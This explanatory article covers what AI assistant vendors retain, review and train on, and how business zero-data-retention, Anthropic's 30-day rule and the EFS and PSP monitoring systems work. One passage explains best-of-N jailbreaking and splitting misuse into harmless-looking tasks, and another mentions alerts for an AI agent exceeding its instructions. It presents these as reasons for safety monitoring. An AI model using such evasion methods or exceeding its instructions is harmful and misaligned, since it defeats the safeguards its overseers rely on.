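# Whether AI systems can be trusted with sensitive personal tasks: what vendors keep, what they train on, and what anyone can check

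## What happens to what you tell an AI assistant?

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of existing text to produce new text. The strongest models are too large for a phone or laptop, so most assistants run on computers that the vendor owns or rents. Whatever a person types or uploads therefore goes to the vendor, and the privacy of the conversation depends on what the vendor does with it.

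Much of that material is sensitive. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of those, 41% (13% of all adults) had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes.

Suppose an office worker with a chronic bowel disease has received a formal warning from their employer about absences. The worker asks an AI assistant for help with the dispute and uploads a hospital letter containing their name, date of birth, diagnosis and a list of drugs. The request also identifies the employer and the manager and describes the dispute. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), all of this is personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The diagnosis is also special category data,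 which the regulation protects more strictly. Some of the material concerns the manager and the doctor who signed the letter, neither of whom had a say in the upload.

### From the phone to the model

The app encrypts the letter before it leaves the device, using the same kind of protocol that protects online banking. Someone listening in on the café's wi-fi can tell which service the worker is contacting and roughly how much data is moving, but little else. This protection ends at the vendor's server, or at a server that another company runs for the vendor, where software decrypts the letter so that the model can process it. The vendor is the letter's recipient, unlike the operator of an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, which passes along scrambled text and has no key to decrypt it. Once the letter is decrypted, staff with the right permissions could in principle read it, and so could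 a hosting company with enough control over the machines.

The next step is inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request. Software extracts the text of the letter, cuts it into short pieces called tokens and turns each into numbers. It then combines those numbers with the model's weights, billions of values fixed during training, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

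This calculation uses the model's weights without changing them, so answering the worker does not by itself train the model. The assistant can still refer to the diagnosis ten messages later because the software resends the earlier conversation with each new message. Deleting the chat does not affect the working copy in the server's memory, which usually expires soon after the reply, though a vendor may keep it longer to save computation.

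### The copies that stay behind

The software around the model makes any lasting record of what you tell an AI assistant. Servers save your request, any files you attach and the reply to a database so that you can reopen the chat later, and vendors may also keep logs to trace faults and abuse. Keeping copies after the service has answered is called retention. Authorised staff, and contractors who store or process data for the vendor, could see these copies.

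According to OpenAI's help page *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, current in November 2026, a saved chat stays in the account until the user deletes it. It then disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already de-identified it or must keep it for security or legal reasons. ChatGPT can save uploaded files separately from the conversation, and deleting the chat does not delete those files. A worker who deletes only the conversation may therefore leave the hospital letter in the account.

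Automated safety checks add another kind of record, because a program called a classifier scores conversations for signs of forbidden use. A letter about bowel disease is unlikely to be flagged, but one that mentions an overdose might be. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company normally removes a chat from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it. If its systems flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, and the worker can't count on shortening those periods by deleting the chat.

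People may also read the conversation. OpenAI says authorised staff or outside contractors may look at user content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It says it logs all such access and limits it to those who need it. On the same page, OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used", which would rule out the hospital letter.

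In 2026, the law professor Théodore Christakis compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five vendors reserve the ability to let people read consumer chats, he writes in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*. If someone has reviewed a Gemini chat, it can remain for up to three years after the user deletes it.

Memory is another place where an assistant's vendor may keep personal information, and people easily confuse it with training. An assistant with memory keeps notes about the user or searches old chats, and the software adds what it finds to later requests. A note might record that the user has Crohn's disease and is in dispute with an employer. Months later, that note could affect an answer about holiday insurance, even though the model's weights have not changed. The note normally lasts until the user removes it, and deleting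 the original chat may leave it in place. To remove a fact, OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat, then check for the same fact in archived chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for another 30 days.

These stores are growing. The August 2026 Axios article *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* describes an optional ChatGPT feature that keeps a record of the apps and websites a person uses. The article argues that whether a company trains on users' prompts is no longer the key distinction, and that people should ask what the system can infer about them and what else the company can do with the information. That is a fair point for the worker, because a stored profile linking an illness to a named person may do more harm than a letter mixed in with other training data.

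### When a conversation becomes training material

Training use means using people's conversations to set or adjust a model's weights. This is separate from answering the user and normally happens later, in batches. The vendor selects conversations, may remove names and other identifiers, and uses them to prepare a new version of the model. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves by "further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out.

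Jennifer King, who led a comparison of six US developers' privacy policies, warned in Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) that a vendor may collect sensitive information for training even when it is in a separate uploaded file. Removing the name and other identifiers from a document like the worker's may not be enough to protect them, because an unusual diagnosis, a town and a description of the employer may together still identify one person.

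A conversation selected for training exists for a while as an ordinary copy in the training system, where engineers and reviewers may have access to it. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep de-identified copies for up to five years. Deleting a chat at this stage keeps it out of future training, but does not remove it from training runs already in progress or from models Anthropic has already trained.

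If a vendor trains a model on a letter you shared with its assistant, it cannot later delete the letter from the model as it could from a database. During training, software compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one and shifts the weights slightly to make the real text more probable. One letter changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and vast numbers of other passages change the same weights before and after it, so the model holds no separate record of the letter. To be sure of removing its influence, the vendor would have to go back to a version of the model from before the letter and repeat the training without it. That is expensive, and few vendors would do it for one person. Usually nobody could recover the letter from the weights, but models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them, and any user might then see the text.

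Whether a vendor keeps a conversation is therefore a separate question from whether it trains on it. OpenAI does not train on a "temporary" chat while it remains temporary, but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A vendor can also train on a conversation, delete every stored copy, and still run a model that the conversation helped to shape. When a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve user data in a copyright case, OpenAI told customers that the order did not change their training choices. ChatGPT has separate settings for memory and training, and switching training off covers only new conversations. A worker who wants the letter to leave as little behind as possible has to deal with the chat, the file, the memory and the training setting separately, preferably before uploading anything.

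### Promises, guarantees and who answers for the data

Nearly all the limits described so far are policy promises, which are commitments in terms, settings or a contract that the vendor could technically break. If the worker deleted the chat, it would disappear from the screen even if an engineer had copied the letter into a test database the day before. Promises still have value because a company that breaks one risks lawsuits, fines and the loss of customers, but those penalties depend on somebody finding out.

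A technical guarantee is a limit built into hardware or software that others can check and the vendor cannot secretly remove. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from Apple devices, is meant to provide one. According to Christakis, Apple designed its servers so that they cannot keep a user's data after handling the request. Users must still trust the chip maker and whoever inspects the software, but this takes less trust than relying on a privacy policy. Christakis found the protections in ordinary consumer chatbots to be "overwhelmingly promise-based".

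Responsibility for the letter depends on which account the worker used. The GDPR distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's instructions. With a personal account, the vendor sets the purposes, including any training, and is the controller. The hosting companies and review contractors it hires for its own operations are typically its processors, and must follow the vendor's documented instructions under the regulation. With an account supplied by an employer, the employer is usually the controller and the vendor its processor. This matters to someone preparing a case against that employer, because OpenAI, for one, offers a compliance interface through which business customers can retrieve files saved in their workspace.

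### What people confide and what they expect

Many people would prefer that vendors kept no health information. In a November 2023 survey of 2,070 adults by the US organisation Consumer Reports, 45% said that a chatbot company should never store it, and 29% accepted its use to train a program (*A.I. Chatbots*, 2024). Most respondents (63%) had not used a chatbot in the previous six months. Among the 429 people who had used one for health, 28% objected to all storage, compared with 50% of everyone else. People may become less wary after finding chatbots useful, or wary people may avoid them, but a survey taken at one time cannot show which.

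In a mid-2024 survey of 3,857 US consumers by the consulting firm Deloitte, 62% of those who already used generative AI said they would discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. The figure is often repeated, but it covers only a minority of the sample and measures stated willingness rather than behavior. In its next survey, of 3,524 consumers in 2025, Deloitte asked more broadly about sharing sensitive information, such as financial or biometric data, with technology companies in general. Only about one in ten were very willing to share it, and more than half were not willing at all, Fineberg, Hupfer and colleagues report.

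The polls from 2026 come closer to the worker's situation. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* is based on a June survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% of whom used chatbots for health. Of these users, 29% were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information, 42% were somewhat comfortable, and 26% were not too or not at all comfortable. Unease does not stop people from sharing, as KFF found that 65% of those who had already uploaded medical information were concerned about its privacy. Among everyone who had used AI for health, 36% said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking up such topics privately, even though the service's staff may read the conversation.

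It is harder to establish how well people understand all this. Christakis, like others, cites a UK study for the claim that 76% of chatbot users lack a basic understanding of the privacy risks. The study, *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), had 41 participants, mostly students and staff recruited through university computer science circles, so the figure cannot represent the British public. The abstract gives the 76%, but the results contain no matching measure of understanding. The number equals the share of participants who took at most one step to protect their privacy when chatting, which measures behaviour, not understanding. A more useful part of the study is an experiment in which the same people answered ten everyday questions in a chat window and ten on a form. They disclosed more in the chat, scoring 15 on average against 12 on the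 researchers' disclosure scale, although they knew in both cases that the answers would stay with the research team.

Better evidence on awareness comes from Grosse and Ebert (2025), who surveyed 3,270 UK adults and found that many did not know how vendors use their data or that they could opt out. Similarly, in DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026, 53% did not know or were unsure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Among AI users, 32% had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as a close friend, a parent or a doctor. DuckDuckGo sells a private chat service and reported unweighted answers from an online panel, so its exact percentages deserve some caution.

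## What do consumer AI services say they keep and train on?

Most vendors disclose somewhere that they train on consumers' conversations, but a user may have to read several documents to find out. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 of these documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these six companies held nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

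The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the researchers based their criteria mainly on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies to all six companies when they serve Californians. The act requires a company to publish a policy listing the kinds of personal information it collected over the past year, where it got them, why it collected them and which third parties received them. The researchers started from each company's main policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to collect the documents a new user would see. They labelled passages by hand under headings such as retention, third-party sharing and excluded data, and a second team member checked each person's work. They also added a heading for training models on chats, because existing privacy law has no such category.

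The researchers concluded that all six companies train on chats by default, though the evidence is weaker for Amazon. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, and the researchers' summary table marks it "not specified". They relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may review and keep interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Vendors also tend to write that they "may" train on chats, which lets them do so without revealing how often they do. The researchers took this wording to mean that the companies do train on chats. That is a sensible assumption for someone deciding whether to upload a hospital letter, but the wording does not confirm it.

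Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely, but under quite different arrangements. ChatGPT stores a saved chat until the user deletes it, much as an email service does. Meta said it keeps information as long as it needs it to provide its products, obey the law or protect its own or others' interests, so users could not work out when it would be deleted. King and colleagues add that all six companies appeared to keep some chats without limit, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

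Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and described no separate treatment for them, so the researchers inferred that teenagers' chats were used for training like anyone else's. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training, and Anthropic did not accept minors but did not check ages at sign-up. OpenAI now lets a parent with a linked account manage a teenager's training setting.

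The companies also differed on uploaded files, such as the office worker's hospital letter. Microsoft excluded the contents of files from Copilot's training, while Amazon, Google and OpenAI said they might use them. OpenAI still lists files and images among the content it may train on. In May 2025, Microsoft was the only one of the six to describe removing names, addresses and sensitive personal data from chats before training. OpenAI now says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, but does not say what they are.

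King and colleagues found that none of the policies made clear when, if ever, a company separates a chat from the user's identity before training. They also found that, in nearly every case, secondary pages described practices missing from the main policy. OpenAI spread its rules over at least six documents. Most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the secondary pages.

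### Seven services compared

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, updated the comparison to February 2026. He added Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the Chinese service DeepSeek, and left out Copilot and Meta AI because each is part of a larger product. Besides policies, he looked at settings screens and warnings, where users often see the important details.

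Christakis writes that every major provider now trains on consumer chats by default, though his table is less definite about DeepSeek. DeepSeek's policy permits training and mentions a right to opt out, but the default and the opt-out setting are unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025) lists DeepSeek as training by default, so users should probably assume that it does.

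The five vendors reserve similar rights to have people review chats, but they warn users very differently. Google warns people in bold type on Gemini's privacy page not to enter confidential information or "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". The others mostly cover the subject in help pages and policies. Google and Anthropic detach a chat from the user's account before a reviewer reads it, but the text can still identify someone, for example if it includes a hospital letter with the patient's name. Users typically cannot find out whether anyone has selected their chat for review.

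Every cell in the two tables below gives the date of its evidence. Cells dated 2025 come from King and colleagues, those dated February 2026 from Christakis, and those dated August 2026 from Axios. The rest come from OpenAI's pages. "Not reported" means the study of that date gives no answer. Vendors revise their terms often, so the 2025 cells are the most likely to be out of date. The rows for ChatGPT and Gemini apply to the most people. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 US users in which ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%.

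| Service | Trains on chats by default? | How to opt out | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes (Nov 2026) | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" (Nov 2026) | On Free and Go plans; chats help select ads (Oct 2026) |
| Claude | Yes (Feb 2026) | Turn off "Help Improve Claude" (Feb 2026) | Presented as ad-free (Feb 2026) |
| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on (Feb 2026) | Turn off "Keep Activity" (Feb 2026) | Presented as ad-free (Feb 2026); Google exploring ads (Aug 2026) |
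| Meta AI | Yes (May 2025) | No clear route (May 2025) | Chats can personalise ads, except on certain sensitive topics (Aug 2026) |
| Copilot | Yes (May 2025) | Opt-out available (May 2025) | Use of chats for ads not reported (May 2025) |
| Grok | Yes (Feb 2026) | Separate settings on X and grok.com (Feb 2026) | Presented as ad-free (Feb 2026) |
| DeepSeek | Policy allows it; default unclear (Feb 2026) | Right stated, route unclear (Feb 2026) | Presented as ad-free (Feb 2026) |

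| Service | Ordinary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats | Human review | Temporary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until deleted, then up to 30 days (Nov 2026) | Longer for safety or legal reasons, no fixed limit (May 2026) | Yes (Dec 2026) | Up to 30 days (Nov 2026) |
| Claude | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; training copies up to 5 years (Feb 2026) | Flagged text 2 years, safety scores 7 years (Feb 2026) | Yes (Feb 2026) | Not kept in history; period not reported (Feb 2026) |
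| Gemini | 18 months by default; user can choose 3 or 36 (May 2025) | Reviewed chats up to 3 years, even after deletion (Feb 2026) | Yes (Feb 2026) | 3 days (2025) |
| Meta AI | No fixed limit (May 2025) | No fixed limit (May 2025) | Yes, according to contractors (2025) | "Incognito Chat", designed to store nothing (Aug 2026) |
| Copilot | Not indefinitely; period not reported (May 2025) | Some apparently without limit (May 2025) | Not reported (May 2025) | Not reported (May 2025) |
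| Grok | Up to 30 days after deletion (Feb 2026) | No separate period disclosed (Feb 2026) | Yes (Feb 2026) | About 30 days, with exceptions (Feb 2026) |
| DeepSeek | Not reported (Feb 2026) | No clear period (Feb 2026) | Yes, when "necessary" (Feb 2026) | Not reported (Feb 2026) |

### Where the opt-outs fall short

If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The worker might give a thumbs up to a well-drafted reply to the manager, and so allow OpenAI to train on the diagnosis mentioned earlier in the conversation. Christakis found that Grok had the same rule, which xAI explained on a help page but not beside the opt-out setting.

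OpenAI also splits the choice about training across several settings. Voice mode has its own setting, and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has one for extra material from the user's coding environment. If someone uses ChatGPT without signing in, their choice applies only in that browser. There is also an exception, though it will affect few people asking about a hospital letter. During sessions in Daybreak, one of OpenAI's Trusted Access programmes for more sensitive work, OpenAI may train on the content even when the user has switched training off. It says this helps it strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse.

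Google users give up more when they opt out. "Keep Activity" controls both the saving of Gemini chats and their use for improving Google's services, so a person who turns it off generally can't return to earlier conversations. Outside the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), they also lose features that depend on saved chats. Even with the setting off, Google stores new chats for up to 72 hours. Someone managing a long illness or a months-long dispute has good reason to keep a history, and may leave the setting on just to do so. ChatGPT lets users turn off training and keep their history, which Christakis regards as a benchmark for other services.

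Most vendors also keep the right to use conversations for safety even after a user opts out. Anthropic, for example, may use chats flagged by its classifiers to improve its internal safety models. In January 2026 the social network X, where many people use Grok, changed its terms to claim a licence over prompts and replies "for any purpose", including training. According to Christakis, the licence appears to undercut the opt-out in X's privacy settings.

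### Anthropic's change of terms

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI developers and listed only Anthropic as not training on users' chats by default. Anthropic trained on a consumer's chat only if the person opted in, for instance by sending feedback, or if the company flagged the chat for breaking its rules. Privacy-conscious users had seen this as a reason to choose Claude.

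Anthropic announced the end of that policy in August 2025. Existing users saw a pop-up window with the new terms and a training switch that was on by default. *Updates to our consumer terms* (Anthropic, 2025) gave them until 8 October to accept the terms and decide; after that, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. (Christakis gives the deadline as 28 September.) New users choose when they sign up. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions, but not business services.

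The new terms applied only to new or resumed conversations. An old chat about the worker's illness would not be covered unless the worker reopened it, and then the current training setting would apply.

Users who agreed to training also let Anthropic keep their data in its back-end systems for up to five years instead of 30 days. The five-year limit applies to copies such as those in de-identified training sets, not to the history that users see in the app. If a user deletes a chat, the usual 30-day limit applies to it instead.

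Anthropic said its purpose was to improve Claude's safety and reasoning. Christakis considers the choice one of the more visible among the services he studied, because Anthropic showed it to every user. But the company set the switch to allow training by default and combined the decisions about training and retention. A person who is happy to help train Claude but wants a short retention period has to delete conversations by hand.

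At least one change shortened storage. Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data*, an older version of its rules, allowed the company to keep feedback for ten years. By February 2026 the limit was five years. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for its most powerful models, but said it did not affect consumer plans.

### Memory and advertising

A vendor can still use a conversation in other ways when training is switched off. By 2025 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all offered some form of memory, and at Microsoft and OpenAI it was on by default. According to an OpenAI help page quoted by King and colleagues, ChatGPT can use memories to shape the queries it sends to outside search companies. So if ChatGPT has noted that the worker has Crohn's disease, a later question about restaurants could lead to a search that mentions the condition. A temporary chat does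 not create memories, but it can draw on existing ones unless the user turns personalisation off at the start.

Vendors can also use the same material to choose ads. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 and is gradually extending them to other regions, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*. The ads appear below replies on the Free and Go plans, but not on more expensive plans. OpenAI can use the current conversation to help choose ads even if personalisation is off. If it is on, OpenAI can also use past chats and memories. Free users can remove ads if they accept lower usage limits and fewer features.

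Christakis found that ad personalisation was on by default in the first US test. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a later prompt that lets users decline personalisation. If they decline, OpenAI relies on the current topic and limited details such as general location and device type to choose ads. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

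OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers never receive conversations or memories, only totals such as views and clicks. It also keeps ads away from conversations about personal health. These commitments do not rule out using a remembered diagnosis to help select an ad beside a chat about holidays, although OpenAI's privacy policy says the company does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users.

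Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), advertisers may also send the company data about users' purchases so that it can measure how well ads work. OpenAI justifies advertising by saying that it pays for wider access to ChatGPT. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the company adds that people often use the service while comparing options or working towards a decision, when an ad may help them find a suitable product. Advertisers would value reaching people at that point for the same reason.

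Meta goes further and uses conversations with Meta AI to personalise content and ads across its services, with exceptions for topics such as health, politics and religion. Google's position may be changing. Christakis reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that there were no plans for ads in Gemini. By August, Axios was describing Google as one of the companies exploring advertising on their chatbots.

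Vendors therefore give health special treatment in advertising, but much less in storage and training. OpenAI excludes ChatGPT for Healthcare from training by default, but that product is a managed workspace for organisations. A patient with an ordinary account gets the ordinary terms unless the vendor has written a separate rule. Christakis proposes that vendors offer consumers a "Sealed Mode" for such conversations, with no training or ads and little human access.

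### Connected accounts and agents

An assistant can also collect personal data that the user never typed. In its privacy policy, OpenAI classes data from connected services as user content, along with prompts and uploaded files, and reserves the right to train on user content unless the person opts out. If the worker connects an email account and asks ChatGPT to find every message from the manager, those messages may fall under the same terms, although OpenAI may set narrower rules for a particular connection. If the worker later disconnects the account, ChatGPT can no longer access the mailbox, but the chats that used the messages remain until the worker deletes them, according to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*.

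Agents, or assistants that carry out tasks, handle more data and share it with more recipients. OpenAI's Dots, for example, can send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. To order a medicine or book an appointment, an agent has to give a pharmacy or clinic some details about the patient. Under OpenAI's policy, information shared with outside search and shopping partners is covered by those companies' own terms, so deleting the chat in ChatGPT does not delete what they received.

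Other features collect still more data. ChatGPT's optional Computer History keeps a record of apps and websites, and people who connect their phone's contacts upload details of friends who may never have used ChatGPT. In July 2026 Google said it would train on photos and other material that people upload through Search unless they opt out. Christakis found that Gemini and Grok each belong to a larger group of services that can automatically share data with one another.

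All five vendors in his study promise in some form not to sell users' data, but they can still share chats with the hosting companies, reviewers and support contractors who work for them. Users usually cannot tell which of these firms can read a conversation. If a person opens an account with a work email address, OpenAI may tell the employer that the account exists, so the worker in the dispute would do better to use a private address.

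### Why vendors want the conversations

OpenAI argues that training on chats makes its models more accurate, safer and better at solving users' specific problems. In a passage that King and colleagues quote, Microsoft says that a wider variety of conversations helps Copilot with regional languages, cultural references and current topics. These arguments have some merit, because real conversations contain misunderstandings, half-finished questions and attempts at misuse that a company might not think to invent. Developers have also used up much of the good text on the public web, which makes their own customers' words more valuable.

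King and colleagues object that these appeals present training as a benefit to everyone and leave out the risks to the user. They call the wording of OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", "guiltshaming", because a person who declines seems to be letting others down. They want vendors to ask permission before training, since most people never change a default.

The best argument for the present opt-out default is that an opt-in system would probably give vendors fewer conversations from a less varied group of people. But the same vendors usually exclude business customers from training unless those customers opt in, so they can run the service without training on every user's conversations. OpenAI's help page gives no figure for how much its models gain from consumer chats, so outsiders can't weigh the benefit against the loss of privacy.

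### From policy to practice

A published policy is good evidence of what a company allows itself to do, and successive versions show when that changed. It is much weaker evidence of what the company actually does. Christakis does not claim to have audited any vendor's systems, and King and colleagues also worked from documents. Neither study could determine whether a deleted chat disappears after 30 days or how many chats human reviewers read.

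Vague wording limits how much readers can learn from vendors' privacy policies. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) tracked AI vendors' policies over time and found that they are much longer than the policies for other kinds of software, require college-level reading ability and remain highly vague. New products and regulators' actions prompted most of the edits. A longer policy may therefore describe more features without making it easier to predict what will happen to a particular document.

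Workers sometimes disclose what the documents leave out. King and colleagues cite a 2025 Business Insider investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the material the contractors shared.

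## What does "zero data retention" mean for business customers?

Businesses can negotiate better terms than consumers get. The strictest is zero data retention, or ZDR, under which the vendor agrees not to store a customer's prompts and replies after answering, with stated exceptions. Many banks, hospitals and law firms require this before using AI on confidential files. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew ZDR for its most capable models, and within three months Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced replacements that change what the term means.

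### What a business contract changes

An organisation can buy a workspace for its employees, such as ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude Enterprise, or use an application programming interface (API) to send requests to a model from its own software. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic makes a similar commitment for its workspaces in *Claude Enterprise*.

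The contract normally includes a data processing agreement, which the GDPR requires between a controller and its processor. The agreement sets rules for security, subcontractors and deletion. It is still a policy promise, but a bank with lawyers and a large budget can enforce it more easily than an individual consumer can.

By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and replies in abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organisations can set their own retention period for a workspace. Customers have to apply for zero data retention and get OpenAI's approval.

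Anthropic also offers ZDR, subject to approval, for its API and for organisations using its coding tool, Claude Code. Ordinary chat in Claude Enterprise falls under standard retention. ZDR may therefore not cover an employee's chats, even if the employer has a ZDR agreement for the API or Claude Code.

### What ZDR leaves out

Suppose the office worker's employer builds a personnel assistant on OpenAI's API, with ZDR switched on. If a manager pastes the hospital letter into a question, OpenAI does not log it. If the software uploads the letter to OpenAI's file store, the letter stays there until someone deletes it. The same applies to saved conversation threads, searchable document collections and batches of requests sent for later processing. OpenAI publishes a table of the features that qualify for ZDR, and the customer's developers have to avoid the others.

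Even features that qualify for zero data retention leave some short-lived copies. To save computation, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results from a prompt on the machine that processed it for up to 24 hours. It stores spoken replies for an hour and the results of background requests for about ten minutes. If the assistant calls an outside tool, such as another company's database, that company's retention rules apply to the data it receives.

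OpenAI also scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. Even under ZDR, it keeps images that its classifier flags so that a person can review them, because US law requires the company to report apparent abuse material. A reviewer could therefore see a medical photograph that the classifier flagged by mistake.

Anthropic's exceptions are broader. It may store a ZDR customer's content when it needs to "comply with law or combat misuse or harm", and it always keeps the results of its safety classifiers. An earlier version of Anthropic's terms also excluded beta products and Workbench, a tool developers use to test prompts, from ZDR.

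### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for prompts and replies on two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which is open only to approved partners. The rule applied on every platform that offered the models, including to customers with zero data retention (ZDR). According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, those customers had to turn on retention in any workspace that used the new models, but could keep ZDR in their other workspaces.

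Anthropic's reason was that some misuse shows up only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Spies and extortionists can also split a campaign into tasks that look harmless on their own. A system that discards each request immediately after checking it can't compare it with later ones.

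OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, describes the same problem in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Her example is someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Together, the questions may reveal a planned attack.

By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. If automated systems flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Eligible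 organisations could ask for audit logs of access to their data and use their own encryption keys.

Many customers found these controls insufficient. A bank that lets a new vendor store its data may have to notify its own clients, amend contracts and pass internal reviews. Some firms also restrict who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and a reviewer at Anthropic would not qualify. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored its secret questions.

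In an August risk report, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

OpenAI did not follow. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system it presented as a way to keep offering ZDR. The Wall Street Journal saw this as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. News of a change at Anthropic leaked the next day.

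On 1 September the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it said it had developed with more than 100 customers. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention.

### How the two replacements work

Both companies still want software to compare requests over time, so they have the customer keep the requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that read a rolling window of activity in the customer's own cloud storage. The systems look for stolen login credentials and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your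 data* that the Safety Case contains neither prompts nor replies.

PSP works much the same way for ZDR customers, except that OpenAI also receives a signal giving the type and severity of the suspected misuse. OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the conversation with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
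|---|---|---|---|
| Where prompts and replies sit | With Anthropic or, for some cloud services, with Amazon or Google | In the customer's cloud account | In storage the customer controls |
| Who holds the keys | Customer-managed keys optional for eligible organisations | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer |
| What reads the text | Automated systems, then approved reviewers if flagged | Automated systems run by Anthropic or the cloud provider | OpenAI's automated systems |
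| What happens after a flag | Anthropic's reviewers can read the conversation | The customer receives a Safety Case without the text | OpenAI receives type and severity; the customer receives the full alert |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer | The customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement |

Alerting the customer is useful if someone has stolen its credentials or an AI agent has gone beyond its instructions, because the customer will want to stop either. It is less useful if the attackers run the account. In that case, OpenAI's signal gives OpenAI some chance to act. Anthropic does not say in its announcement what the company itself learns from a Safety Case, although its real-time classifiers still screen all requests.

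### "Our staff cannot see it"

Customer-managed keys give a business more control over stored conversations. The business keeps the encryption key in its own cloud account, and a program needs permission to use the key before it can read the text. The business can log each use of the key, and it can make the stored copies unreadable by withdrawing permission. But the vendor's monitoring software needs that permission to work, so in normal operation it decrypts and reads the conversations.

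A promise that staff cannot see the text is therefore much weaker than a guarantee that the vendor's systems cannot read it. The DeepLearning.AI article makes this point about both companies. An engineer who can change the monitoring software could in principle make it send back whole sentences instead of a category label. Internal controls may well prevent this, but the customer's key log would record that the program opened a file but not what it did with the contents.

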